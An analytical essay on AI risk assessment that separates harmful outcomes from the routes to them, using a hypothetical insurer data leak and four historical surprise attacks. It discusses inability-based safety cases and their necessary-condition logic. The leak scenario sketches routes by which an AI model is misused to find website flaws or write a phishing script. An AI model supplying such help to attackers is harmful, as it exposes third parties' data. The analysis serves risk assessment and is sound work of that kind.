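# Mechanism-anchored threat models and AI harms that arrive by unexpected routes

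## Threat models, routes and outcomes

AI developers, and the lawmakers who regulate them, assess catastrophic risk mostly by naming specific ways an AI model could cause a disaster. A standard example is a person without scientific training who makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. The developer tests whether the model can supply the difficult steps, and adds safeguards if it can. Militaries prepare for attack in much the same way, and historians have found a weakness in this approach. The defenders at Pearl Harbor in 1941 and in Israel in 1973 knew that war was possible but prepared for a different form of it from the one that came. AI risk assessment may have the same weakness. Finding out requires distinguishing the harm from the way it comes about, and the usual vocabulary of AI safety tends to blur the two.

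### One outcome, three routes

Take an insurance company that holds its customers' medical histories, and suppose that these files end up on the open internet. That is the *outcome*: the harm itself, however it comes about. A *route* is the sequence of steps from a cause to the outcome (many authors say "pathway"). Here are three routes to the leak, all of which involve the same AI model:

- A criminal with no hacking skills asks the model to find a flaw in the insurer's website, gets in, copies the files and publishes them.
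- A claims clerk with a grudge and a valid password asks the model for an ordinary script that copies the files a few hundred at a time, then posts them online.
- The insurer runs the model as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by itself, and the agent saves a backup in a folder that anyone on the internet can open.

Suppose that the model's developer has thought only of the criminal. A *threat model* is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what means, against what target and under what conditions. The developer's threat model is that, after the model's public release, an unskilled outsider uses it to find software flaws in a company's website. So the developer measures how well the model finds such flaws, sets a score above which it will add stronger safeguards, and trains the model to refuse requests to break into other people's sites. This is *mechanism-anchored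 assessment*, in which the tests, thresholds and safeguards all depend on particular routes to harm that the assessor named in advance.

The model turns out to be bad at finding flaws, so the developer concludes that the risk is low. But the clerk's script doesn't require that skill, and nothing about it would prompt the model to refuse, since copying files is ordinary office work. The backup case involves no harmful request at all. Both are *unexpected routes* to an outcome the developer had foreseen.

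Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide risk modelling into laying out the causal steps from a hazard (the source of the risk) to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. They complain that published estimates for AI mostly measure only what models can do. They regard a capability as a source of risk rather than a risk itself, so a test score is one input to a risk model, along with facts about who would attack, what they would attack and how. In the weapons example in Chin (2025), *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The consequence is what this section calls the outcome, and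 everything before it is part of the route.

Whether an outcome counts as foreseen depends on how broadly the assessor words it. If the developer had written down "criminals steal the files", the description would include the route, and a misplaced backup would not count as a way of reaching that outcome. Wording can also be too broad. Everyone foresees that something will go wrong with customer data somewhere, but that is too vague to prepare for. It seems fair to call an outcome foreseen only if someone responsible described the harm specifically enough to act on and left open how it would happen.

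### Attackers and accidents

The word "threat" suggests someone who intends harm. Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that deals with such adversaries, for example cybercriminals or terrorist groups. Chin avoids the term because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also uses "risk modelling", which it defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise, noting that the two terms are often used interchangeably and that "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

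Usage elsewhere is looser. LessWrong's *Threat Models (AI)*, a topic page on a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI catastrophe, gives two definitions, neither of which requires a malicious actor. The first is a story of how a particular risk plays out. The second, fuller definition comes from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who wants a threat model to explain both how people come to build human-level AI and how that AI leads to catastrophe.

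The choice of word matters in practice because an attacker is easier to specify than an accident. The Code describes one class of outside attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, and who start with no access to the target. A security team can build and test a defence against that description, but an accident has no budget or skill level to specify. The same glossary's entry for "insider threats" covers hostile operations by people or AI systems with inside access and, at the end, accidental leakage of a model. The remedies also differ. Chin's remedies for deliberate misuse include identity checks on customers, disruption of malicious users and stronger security, while those for unintentional harm include clearer accountability and analysis of the causes of past failures. A developer who considers only attackers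 could adopt every remedy for misuse and overlook those for unintentional harm.

The wide sense of "threat model", which covers "who or what", is therefore more useful for studying AI incidents. Under the narrow sense, there would be no threat model to compare with the insurer's misplaced backup.

### Five points of comparison

A threat model can be wrong in at least five ways even when its author foresaw the outcome. Each row below changes one of the developer's assumptions about the criminal and the website.

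| Point | What the developer expected | What happens instead |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An outsider | The clerk with a password |
| Means | A flaw in the software | A phone script, written by the model, that talks an employee out of a password |
| Target | The insurer's website | A printing firm that mails the insurer's letters and holds the same files |
| Timing or stage | After the model's public release | During a trial at the insurer, while the developer is still running its tests |
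| Cause | Intent | The accident with the backup |

Scholars of war have long considered means, target and timing. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, reports that the former Israeli chief of staff Chaim Bar-Lev divided surprise into method, place and time. Chorev (1996), in *Surprise Attack*, takes a longer list from the strategist Michael Handel, which includes speed of movement, new technology, new doctrine and the political and military goals of the war. Neither list includes the actor or the cause. An army that faces a familiar enemy across a border has little need to ask who might attack, or whether they might do so by mistake. Both questions matter for AI, and Chin treats them as separate dimensions of risk: whether anyone intended the harm, and whether it came from a human, an AI or the two together.

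These five points are the standard for assessing both the historical surprise attacks and the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026. Every real event differs from every threat model in some detail, so a critic can always find differences to list under these points. A difference matters when it defeats a test, a threshold or a safeguard. For example, nothing changes if the criminal lives in a different country from the one the developer imagined. And if the insurer encrypts its backups and keeps the key elsewhere, the misplaced folder does no harm, even though the incident differs from the threat model in actor, means and cause.

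### The necessary-condition argument

Mechanism-anchored assessments often end in an argument of this form:

1. The harm cannot happen unless some condition holds.
2. The condition does not hold.
3. So the harm will not happen.

The logic is valid. In the insurer's case, the condition is that the model can find flaws in websites. Tests show that it can't, so the developer concludes that the model won't lead to a leak. Israel's military intelligence reasoned this way shortly before the 1973 war. Chorev recounts that its director believed Israeli air superiority ruled out an Arab attack.

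The weak point is the opening premise. If the condition was never necessary, the argument fails, however sound the evidence that the condition is absent. A little probability makes this plainer. Write $H$ for the harm and $C$ for the condition. Then

$$P(H) = P(H \mid C)\,P(C) + P(H \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C).$$

Whoever calls $C$ necessary sets $P(H \mid \text{not } C)$ to zero. Suppose that it is really 5%, that the harm has a 50% chance if the condition holds, and that the developer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that it does. The total risk is then 14%. Excellent testing brings the 20% down to 1%, and the total falls to about 5.5%. Further testing of the same kind can never push it below 5%, because all that remains is the part that nobody measured. (The figures are invented; the floor is not.)

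In AI safety, the best-known version is the "inability argument" that a system is safe because it is too weak to do serious damage. Developers can use it in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such a case, breaking the general claim of inability into a set of capability "red lines" and evidence that the system crosses none of them. The paper offers the sketch only as an illustration and does not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound.

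*Safety Cases* (2024) gives the argument's standard structure in more detail. A red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm, identifies strategies that users or AI systems could use to bring about unacceptable outcomes. It then designs proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. The argument's premises are that the system fails the tasks even after extra training on them, that this training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has, and that the system remains incapable throughout its use. The argument also requires the red team to be competitive with users and AI systems at finding harmful strategies.

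Most of this concerns what the system can do, which developers can test experimentally. The claim of necessity rests on the last premise, which is very hard to check, though the paper deserves credit for stating it. The premise compares one team with everyone who will ever use the system. Those users could find a route the team missed without being cleverer, because their jobs, access and motives are more varied. Accidents are a further difficulty. Chin separates risks that arise because a model succeeds at something from risks that arise because it fails, and the misplaced backup is a failure. Evidence that the model is weak should not reassure the insurer about that case, because a weaker model may well be more likely to put the file in the wrong folder.

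The argument still has value because some conditions are necessary. For example, physics makes it impossible to build a nuclear bomb without fissile material. But the argument is only as strong as the grounds for calling a condition necessary, and it is weak if the only grounds are that nobody could think of another way to reach the outcome.

### Between situational and fundamental surprise

Shmuel Bar, a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, distinguishes two kinds of surprise in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* (2025), according to how wrong the defender's picture of the world was. He credits the distinction to the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir. A *situational surprise* comes from a known threat that analysts thought possible but improbable in the circumstances or at that time. A *fundamental surprise* comes from a threat they had never considered. Bar partly blames fundamental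 surprises on the "streetlight effect", in which an intelligence service asks for information about the threats it already knows of, and the answers confirm its view of what the threats are. After a situational surprise, the defender already has linguists, sources and analysts who know the enemy, but after a fundamental one it has to develop them while the fighting goes on.

Wears and Webb (2011), in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, list four differences that Lanir drew between situational and fundamental surprise. A fundamental surprise refutes basic beliefs about how things work. Nobody can say beforehand what to watch for to detect one. Advance information would avert a situational surprise, but with a fundamental surprise the information is itself the shock. People learn easily from situational surprises but badly from fundamental ones.

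An unexpected route to a foreseen outcome falls between a situational surprise and a fundamental one, because the outcome was within people's picture of what could happen but the route was not. In organisation theory, *Clues, Cues and Complexity* includes "expected events that take unexpected shapes" among surprises, and classifies surprises by whether people expected the issue and whether they expected the process. Eight to Late's *Organisational surprise and its relevance to project management* (2013) summarises this classification and labels the relevant category "expected issue, unexpected process".

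The incident that Wears and Webb studied belongs there. A large American teaching hospital lost almost all its computer systems for 67 hours and had to cancel operations and divert ambulances. The hospital had suffered a total failure 13 years earlier, so the outage itself was less of a shock than the reason it lasted so long. After a piece of hardware failed, the system would not restart because an abandoned project had changed permissions that the technical staff believed only a saboteur could change, and had left behind software they did not know was there. Wears and Webb remark that people at the hospital could broadly anticipate the consequences of future failures, if not their causes. That knowledge was useful during the outage, when staff kept track of patients with a registration system reserved for mass casualties. As far as anyone knows, no patient was harmed.

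Experts disagree about which label fits a given event. Bar calls the 1973 war situational, since Egypt and Syria were the main focus of Israeli intelligence. Shapira (2025), in *Early Warning Revisited*, reports that Lanir himself called it fundamental, because it showed Israelis that their view of their own strength was false. Bar says that the attacks of 11 September 2001 may count as fundamental for the United States, whose intelligence requirements did not include the use of hijacked airliners as weapons, but notes that Israel had rehearsed against exactly that scenario. So the label depends on whose beliefs one examines, and which ones. One can avoid most of the dispute by asking separately whether the defender foresaw the outcome and whether it foresaw the route.

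Separating outcomes from routes also has a practical use. An assessor has nothing specific to watch for if nobody has conceived of the threat, but can do more if the outcome is known and the list of routes is in doubt. Two approaches try to make use of this.

*Indicator-based assessment* means choosing in advance observable signs that should become more likely as a danger approaches, then watching for them. Intelligence services call their version "indications and warning". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes applying it to loss of control, a state in which people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does.

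*Outcome-based assessment* starts with a harm, such as the insurer's files appearing on the open internet, and searches backwards for every way it could happen. Engineers do this with fault trees, diagrams with the harm at the top and branches below showing the combinations of events that could cause it. Touzet and colleagues adapt fault trees, among other techniques, to AI.

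## Four surprise attacks and the routes the defenders expected

The United States in 1941 and 2001, and Israel in 1973 and 2023, suffered surprise attacks whose general outcome their governments had feared. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) groups all four as attacks that came in unexpected places, at unexpected times and in novel ways. It also lists several reasons why attacks surprise people. The attacker may deceive them, they may be busy with something else, or a bureaucracy may keep the warning from the person who needs it. Any of these can happen to a defender who hasn't assumed a wrong route, so the four attacks are evidence of a weakness in mechanism-anchored assessment only to the extent that a wrong assumption about the route caused the surprise.

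Hindsight can also make us unfair to the defenders. Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote the standard history of the intelligence before Pearl Harbor, observed that relevant signals are far easier to pick out after the event, when everyone knows which disaster they pointed to. The 9/11 Commission quoted her warning before it judged anyone.

### Pearl Harbor, 1941

Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, was the main base of the American Pacific Fleet. The Roberts Commission (1942), which President Roosevelt set up eleven days after the attack, found that the State, War and Navy Departments had all thought war in the Pacific inevitable unless the governments involved reconciled their policies.

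American officials had also foreseen an air raid on the base. In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy, Frank Knox, wrote to the Secretary of War that hostilities could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet there. He ranked the dangers by importance and probability, with aerial bombing first and aerial torpedoes second, followed by sabotage, submarines, mines and shelling. Knox considered the defences satisfactory against everything except the two kinds of air attack. Lieutenant General Walter Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, and Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, received copies.

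In March, Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, the officers in charge of the Army's and the Navy's aircraft in Hawaii, signed the Naval Base Defense Air Force and Hawaiian Air Force's *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action* (1941). They judged that the most likely and most dangerous attack on Oahu was an air attack, probably from carriers that had come within 300 miles. They thought a dawn raid had a high probability of complete surprise whatever patrols the Americans flew, and that the defending fighters might be slow to take off.

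On 7 December the forces on Oahu were nevertheless guarding against other threats. Ten days earlier Washington had sent warnings to both commanders. Kimmel's was explicitly a war warning, and it listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula (the neck of land north of Malaya) and possibly Borneo as the places where Japanese troops seemed about to land. Washington told Short that hostile action was possible at any moment and ordered him to carry out whatever reconnaissance he thought necessary without alarming civilians. Neither message mentioned an air raid on Hawaii.

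Within an hour Short ordered Alert No. 1, the lowest of three levels of alert. It was a defence against sabotage and uprisings, "with no threat from without". No. 2 added defence against aircraft, ships and submarines, and No. 3 sent every unit to its battle position.

The Army then parked its aircraft close together so guards could protect them from saboteurs. Knox flew to Hawaii after the attack, and he observed in the Navy Department's *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President* that this bunching had made the Japanese raid more effective. Both services lost most of their planes on the ground. The precaution against sabotage therefore added to the harm of overlooking an air attack.

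Short explained his choice in 1944 to an Army inquiry, whose findings appear in the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Critical Period*. He testified that everything had suggested to him that the War Department expected nothing worse than sabotage. His second reason was that a higher alert would have disrupted the training of aircrews and the ferrying of aircraft to the Philippines. This reason matters because it has little to do with what he expected. Preparing for an air raid would have disrupted that work every day, for an unknown number of days.

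Short had also reported his decision. His reply to Washington read, in part, "Report Department alerted to prevent sabotage", and senior officials marked it as noted without objecting. Short took their silence for approval. After he had chosen the alert, two more messages from Washington, on 27 and 28 November, mentioned sabotage or subversion, which seemed to confirm that he had understood correctly. The Board did not accept that the wording of the warnings excused him. Commanders in the Philippines, in Panama and on the American west coast had received similar messages, and all reported stronger measures. In October the Army's Chief of Staff, George Marshall, had objected to Short's plan to use airmen as guards against saboteurs.

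The Navy worried more about submarines. Kimmel ordered his ships to attack any Japanese submarine found in the operating areas around Oahu. On the morning of the raid, the Navy's dawn patrol flew south, where he had reason to suspect an attack, but the Japanese carriers were to the north.

#### The torpedo nets

The fleet had no nets around its battleships, and the reasoning about them is the clearest case of a necessary-condition argument in the records of the attack. In February 1941 the Chief of Naval Operations, Harold Stark, wrote to Kimmel about protection against aircraft torpedoes. A torpedo dropped from an aircraft dives when it hits the water and strikes the bottom if the harbour is too shallow. According to the Navy Department's *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks, Pearl Harbor* (1941), planners could assume that a successful drop needed at least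 75 feet of water, and that 150 feet was desirable. British aircraft had recently torpedoed Italian battleships at Taranto, in water that Stark put at 84 to 90 feet. Pearl Harbor was 45 feet deep. Claude Bloch, the admiral in charge of the naval district, gave the depth as one of his reasons for not recommending nets. Congress's Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack found that Kimmel agreed with him until someone developed a lighter net.

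In June the Navy withdrew the premise. The Navy Department's *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks* (1941) reported that American and British torpedoes sometimes made initial dives of much less than 75 feet, so an anchored ship was not safe in water of any depth. But the letter also advised that an attack was "much more likely" in water of 60 feet or more, so a reader at Pearl Harbor could accept the correction and still conclude that the danger was elsewhere.

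Torpedoes were an old weapon, but the Japanese had fitted theirs with vanes to make them work in shallow water, and those torpedoes did most of the damage to the fleet. The Navy had treated the depth of the harbour as a fixed obstacle, but an enemy could overcome it with a few months and some carpentry or metalwork. Depth was only one reason the Navy didn't install torpedo nets. Stark also mentioned the crowded harbour and the need for room to manoeuvre, and the existing nets were heavy, expensive and slow to lay. The battleships might therefore have been just as exposed even if the Navy had known that torpedoes could work there.

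#### The last hour, and what else went wrong

On the morning of the attack, an American destroyer and a patrol plane sank a small submarine outside the harbour. The report reached the naval base at 7:12, more than forty minutes before the first bombs, and the Navy sent a ship to investigate but issued no alert. The Navy had prepared for this very danger, so the warning failed for a different reason. Bloch wondered whether it might be the start of something, but dismissed the idea because there had been so many doubtful submarine reports before.

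Meanwhile, an Army radar crew had picked up a large flight of aircraft about 130 miles away. The station should have closed at seven, but one man had stayed on to practise. He reported the flight to an inexperienced lieutenant, who knew American planes might be in the area and assumed the crew had detected them.

The Roberts Commission concluded that the warnings before Pearl Harbor had only increased the officers' fears of sabotage and submarines, and that nobody considered the state of readiness needed against an air raid. The senior officers in Hawaii all thought the chance of an air raid was practically nil while the fleet was there. This supports the idea that an assumed route shaped how people read the evidence. But an air raid was already first on the official list of dangers, so a longer list would not have helped. The daily orders did not reflect that ranking. The Army Board called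 the contrast between the officers' forecasts and their later testimony "startling". Men who had signed documents that put an air raid first later swore that it had taken them by surprise.

Poor information sharing explains another large part of the failure. Martin and Bellinger had written that the available aircraft could search the ocean all around Oahu for only a very short time, so such patrols made sense only if other intelligence narrowed down the date. Defence against the most likely attack therefore depended on a warning. Dorn (1995), who reviewed for the Pentagon the blame placed on Kimmel and Short, found that Washington had not given them all the intelligence from Magic, its decoding of Japanese diplomatic messages. Kimmel learned on 2 December that American intelligence had lost track of several Japanese carriers, but did not tell Short. Kimmel also assumed that the Army was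 running its radar all day, and Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, but neither asked the other.

The Japanese fleet helped preserve the surprise by keeping radio silence while stations on land sent false traffic. Real reports were also hard to pick out from a great deal of noise. Amy Zegart, a scholar of intelligence at the Hoover Institution, notes that there had been several false alarms about a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and regards the disaster mainly as a failure of coordination. That seems right about the surprise itself, but the route the defenders expected better explains why the attack did so much damage, especially to the aircraft parked in rows.

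### Israel, 1973

In the first hours of the Six-Day War of 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. It then captured the Sinai Peninsula as far as the Suez Canal. Israeli leaders knew that Egypt wanted the territory back, and if war came again, they planned to call up the reserves and rush them to the border. That would take time, and Israel assumed that visible Egyptian preparations would give it 48 hours of unmistakable warning, according to Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*.

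Copple describes "the Concept" as an informal checklist, widely accepted in Israeli intelligence, of what would come before a war. Under the Concept, Egypt would not go to war unless it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from hitting back deep inside Egypt. This was reasonable, because an Egyptian army in the open desert would be vulnerable to Israeli aircraft. Egypt would first have to disable Israel's airfields, and it lacked the means to do so. Egyptian military doctrine, which came from the Soviet Union, also called for opening a war with a bombing campaign against the enemy's airpower.

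Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, therefore had his analysts watch Egypt's airfields for signs of such a campaign. He believed the Egyptian air force would not be ready before the winter of 1973.

Egypt got round the condition by planning a more limited war. Its planners dropped the idea of attacking the airfields because they accepted that they would lose too many aircraft. President Anwar Sadat also settled for much less territory. Expelling Israel from the whole of Sinai by force would have required control of the air, or close to it. But Sadat needed only to cross the canal, hold a strip of the far bank and break the diplomatic deadlock. Anti-aircraft missiles based on the Egyptian side could protect a strip about ten kilometres deep, and infantry with anti-tank missiles could hold it against Israeli armour. Egypt had been buying both kinds of missile from the Soviet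 Union since late 1972, along with fighter aircraft. Anyone waiting for long-range bombers would have thought these purchases irrelevant.

Copple describes the plan as a crossing followed by a breakout across Sinai. Egypt did have plans to go further than the crossing, but its chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly, opposed using them. On 14 October, under pressure to help Syria, Egypt sent its tanks beyond the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles, and Israel destroyed about 250 of them in a day. So the Concept was roughly right about the war it described, and the error was to treat a condition for that kind of war as a condition for any war.

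The ground preparations were visible, but Egypt had given an innocent explanation for them. Its army had held yearly exercises near the canal since the late 1960s, so the Israelis were used to seeing troops surge there. About a week before the attack, Egypt announced that it was calling up reservists for that year's exercise, and on 4 October it let it be known that 20,000 of them had gone home. Israel's commanders recognised the danger only on 5 October, when more infantry and munitions were already on their way to the canal. They began a partial call-up the next morning, at least two days later than their own plan required. The final warning put the attack at about sunset, but the attack came at two in the afternoon.

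Egypt's deception and Israel's expectations about the route of attack both contributed to the surprise, and it is difficult to say how much each mattered. Egypt needed only to keep the Israelis in doubt for a couple of days, not to hide its army, and the Concept gave analysts a professional reason to accept the reassuring interpretation of each signal. If they had been watching for a canal crossing, they would have given more weight to the troop movements and less to the quiet airfields. Copple lists the misdirected collection first among the reasons for the failure, and the Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, also blamed the intelligence directorate's persistence with the Concept.

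Two other explanations deserve some weight. Many Israelis thought that Sadat would not attack an army he knew to be stronger. That was a judgement about his intent, and it would have misled them whatever route they expected. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph also blames much of the failure on Zeira personally. Zeira controlled special listening devices inside Egypt and let his superiors believe the devices were on when they were off. On Bar-Joseph's account, the leaders were reassured partly because they thought they had a source of intelligence that was not in use. Still, a false belief about the route explains more here than in the other three attacks.

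### 11 September 2001

In July 1995, six years before al Qaeda's hijackers struck New York and Washington, American intelligence agencies jointly predicted terrorist attacks on American soil. Their assessment named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the targets at risk, according to *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. The assessment also warned that the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 had meant to kill many people.

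Several agencies had thought about aircraft too, each with a different route in mind:

- A commission on aviation security under Vice President Al Gore, which followed an airliner crash in 1996, concentrated on bombs placed aboard planes.
- An intelligence briefing for President Clinton in December 1998 described a plan to hijack a plane and win the release of prisoners, among them Omar Abdel Rahman, known as the "Blind Sheikh".
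- NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, practised against aircraft used as weapons, but assumed that they would come from overseas. Its fighters would then have time to intercept them.

The 2001 hijackers took over domestic flights and had no interest in bargaining. NORAD's planners had briefly considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon. They set it aside as unrealistic, and as a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. (That airliner, too, was to have come from abroad.)

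The Federal Aviation Administration came closest. In August 1999 its intelligence analysts listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the ways al Qaeda might take a plane. They judged it unlikely because it would offer no opportunity for the dialogue that could free Rahman and other prisoners. Like the Concept, this was an inference from a supposed aim. But al Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in Africa the year before without asking to negotiate.

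Some people had therefore imagined this kind of attack. In 1995 an accomplice in an earlier plot told the Philippine police about a discussion of flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters. In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need orders from the president, and that there was no procedure for getting those orders. The exercise ended without a clear answer.

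The Commission found that nobody did the work that should have followed. Since Pearl Harbor, American intelligence had developed methods against surprise attack with four common elements: think through how an attack might be launched, choose telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those signs, and arrange defences or at least a trigger for earlier warning. Analysts had not applied these methods to aircraft as weapons, but they had applied them to al Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which everyone already regarded as catastrophic.

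The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never examined the problem from the attackers' side. The Commission believed that if it had, it would soon have noticed that the terrorists' main difficulty was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Flight training would then have been an obvious thing to watch for. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorists' interest in aircraft training in Arizona, and in August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The CIA's leaders were briefed on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but this had no effect on warning.

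This is the best evidence in any of the four cases that a neglected route can make a signal meaningless, but it is a claim about what would have happened and calls for caution. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of threat reports. An analyst could have written a similar paper about trucks, boats or crop-dusters. The Commission replied, in effect, that even a modest study would have exposed weaknesses worth fixing. Its suggestions included stronger cockpit doors, air marshals on domestic flights and telling crews about a kind of hijacking nobody had trained them for. Some of these measures would have been nearly as useful even if nobody had guessed the exact plot.

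Information also failed to move between agencies, and this failure did not depend on the route of the attack. The CIA followed two future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, to a meeting in Malaysia in January 2000 but lost them in Bangkok. They flew to Los Angeles without anyone telling the FBI or the immigration service to look out for them. The director of the CIA heard about Moussaoui's arrest before the attacks in 2001, but the FBI's acting director did not hear of it until 11 September. The Commission doubted that putting Mihdhar and Hazmi on a watchlist would have stopped the plot by itself, because neither was a pilot and al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. It thought the FBI might have discovered more by following them patiently, without first having to work out what they were planning.

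Leaders had also underestimated the scale of the threat. Before the attacks, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. A week before 11 September, Clarke, who was as worried as anyone in the government, asked his superiors to imagine the day after an attack that had killed hundreds of Americans. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. A government that expects hundreds of deaths will reject expensive measures that it would accept to prevent thousands, even if it has predicted the route correctly.

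### Israel, 7 October 2023

More than a year before Hamas attacked from Gaza, Israeli intelligence obtained the plan, a Hamas document of about 40 pages that the Israelis code-named Jericho Wall. It described a barrage of rockets, drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. Hamas did nearly all of this on 7 October. About 1,200 people died in the attack, and the gunmen took about 250 hostages.

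Copple reports that officials had dismissed the plan as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". They thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities and implausible given how Israel would respond. Copple objects that they did not consider what Hamas believed it could gain, or that Hamas might have a different idea of a rational risk. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. An officer responsible for the Gaza border called the scenario imaginary.

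The border defences reflected a more limited idea of the threat, based on the rockets and tunnels that had been the main dangers in earlier rounds of fighting. Israel had an interception system for the rockets, and in 2021 it finished a barrier about 65 kilometres long, with a sensor-lined concrete wall underground to stop tunnels. The part above ground was a steel fence about six metres high, with cameras, radar and remote-controlled machine guns. The system allowed Israel to watch the border with a small garrison.

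The barrier had been good protection against tunnels, but Hamas went through the fence instead. Drones dropped explosives on the communication towers and remote-controlled guns, and then bulldozers and explosive charges opened the fence. With the cameras and communication links down, commanders could not see how many breaches there were. The defenders had depended on the barrier both to delay attackers and to detect where they were, and they lost both functions at once.

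The Israeli military's own inquiry, published in February 2025, found that its planners had assumed that, at worst, Hamas could send ground forces across the border at eight points. Hamas used more than 60 routes. The inquiry also found that intelligence officers had for years believed Hamas to be deterred and more interested in governing Gaza than in a full-scale war. The night before the attack, they noticed that Hamas members were activating Israeli SIM cards. Senior officers discussed this and other signs but, as similar activity had come to nothing before, concluded that an attack was not imminent.

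Israel had a document that set out the correct route, and an analyst pointed to it, but the document made little difference because senior people were sure that Hamas neither could nor would attack that way. This was a more basic error than expecting the eight crossing points, which could also be called the wrong route. The garrison and the barrier might have coped with a raid of that size. A more complete list of routes does not help an organisation that discounts the entry it most needs. Copple calls this a repetition of the mistakes of 1973. The confidence about deterrence was similar, but the mistake about the route was less so. In 1973 the analysts watched the wrong airfields because of a condition they thought Egypt had to meet, whereas in 2023 they had been told what to watch for.

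### The attacks compared

The table compares the attacks on the same five points as the insurer's leak. In all four cases the defenders were right that the cause would be a deliberate attack, so these histories offer no guidance on accidental harm. The cases are also a selection of failures, so they can show how an assumed route misleads people, but not how often it does. Copple cites a contrary case, the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022, in which American and British intelligence expected an attack, watched the preparations for it and were right.

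| Point | Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Israel, 1973 | 11 September 2001 | Israel, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Expected in Hawaii: local saboteurs and submarines. Came: a carrier fleet | Egypt and Syria, as expected | Expected: hijackers who wanted to bargain. Came: trained pilots willing to die | Hamas, as expected, but in far greater numbers |
| Means | Expected: sabotage or submarine attack. Came: bombs, and torpedoes adapted to shallow water | Expected: air strikes on Israeli airfields first. Came: a canal crossing under the cover of missiles | Expected: bombs on board, or hostage-taking. Came: airliners flown into buildings | Expected: rockets, tunnels and limited raids. Came: a mass assault through the fence after drones had disabled its cameras and guns |
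| Target | Expected: the Philippines or South-East Asia. Came: the fleet and airfields on Oahu | Expected: airfields. Came: the line of forts along the canal | Expected: aircraft and their passengers. Came: the World Trade Center and the Pentagon as well | Expected: at worst, eight crossing points. Came: more than 60 routes, to bases, villages and a music festival |
| Timing or stage | Expected: not while talks continued in Washington. Came: before Japan had broken them off | Expected: winter at the earliest, with 48 hours' warning. Came: on 6 October, before the reserves were ready | Expected by NORAD: a flight from overseas, with time to intercept. Came: domestic flights, with almost no time | Expected: nothing imminent. Came: at dawn the next morning |
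| Cause | Intent, as expected | Intent, as expected | Intent, as expected | Intent, as expected |
| How far the expected route explains the failure | In part: it explains the parked aircraft and some of the reasoning about nets. Poor sharing of information, divided command and deception explain much of the surprise | Largely, with help from Egyptian deception and a belief that Sadat was deterred | In part: nobody analysed the route, so the signs of it meant little. Poor sharing and an underestimate of the threat's scale also mattered | Less than in the other cases: Israel had the plan, and misjudged Hamas's ability and intent |

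## Whether specific or general warning works better

Before the attacks on Pearl Harbor and on Israel in 2023, the defenders had written descriptions of the route the attackers would take, but they were still surprised. Scholars of intelligence disagree about what would have prevented these surprises, and much of the disagreement is about how specific a warning needs to be.

*Tactical warning* concerns a particular incident, target or perpetrator, and lets a defender alert forces already in place. *Strategic warning* concerns long-term developments, and gives a government time to move money, write contingency plans and form alliances. In a Small Wars Journal column, Robert Haddick takes these definitions from a 2003 CIA essay and counts both Pearl Harbor and 11 September as tactical surprises, because the United States had been planning for a war with Japan for decades and already knew about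 al Qaeda.

### Noise, and remedies that cause new errors

Wohlstetter argued in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) that the Americans had relevant reports in 1941 but could not pick them out from the "noise", her word for incomplete and conflicting information. Other reports suggested that Japan might strike Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Several agencies each held a few of the relevant reports, and secrecy rules and ordinary bureaucratic delay kept anyone from combining them.

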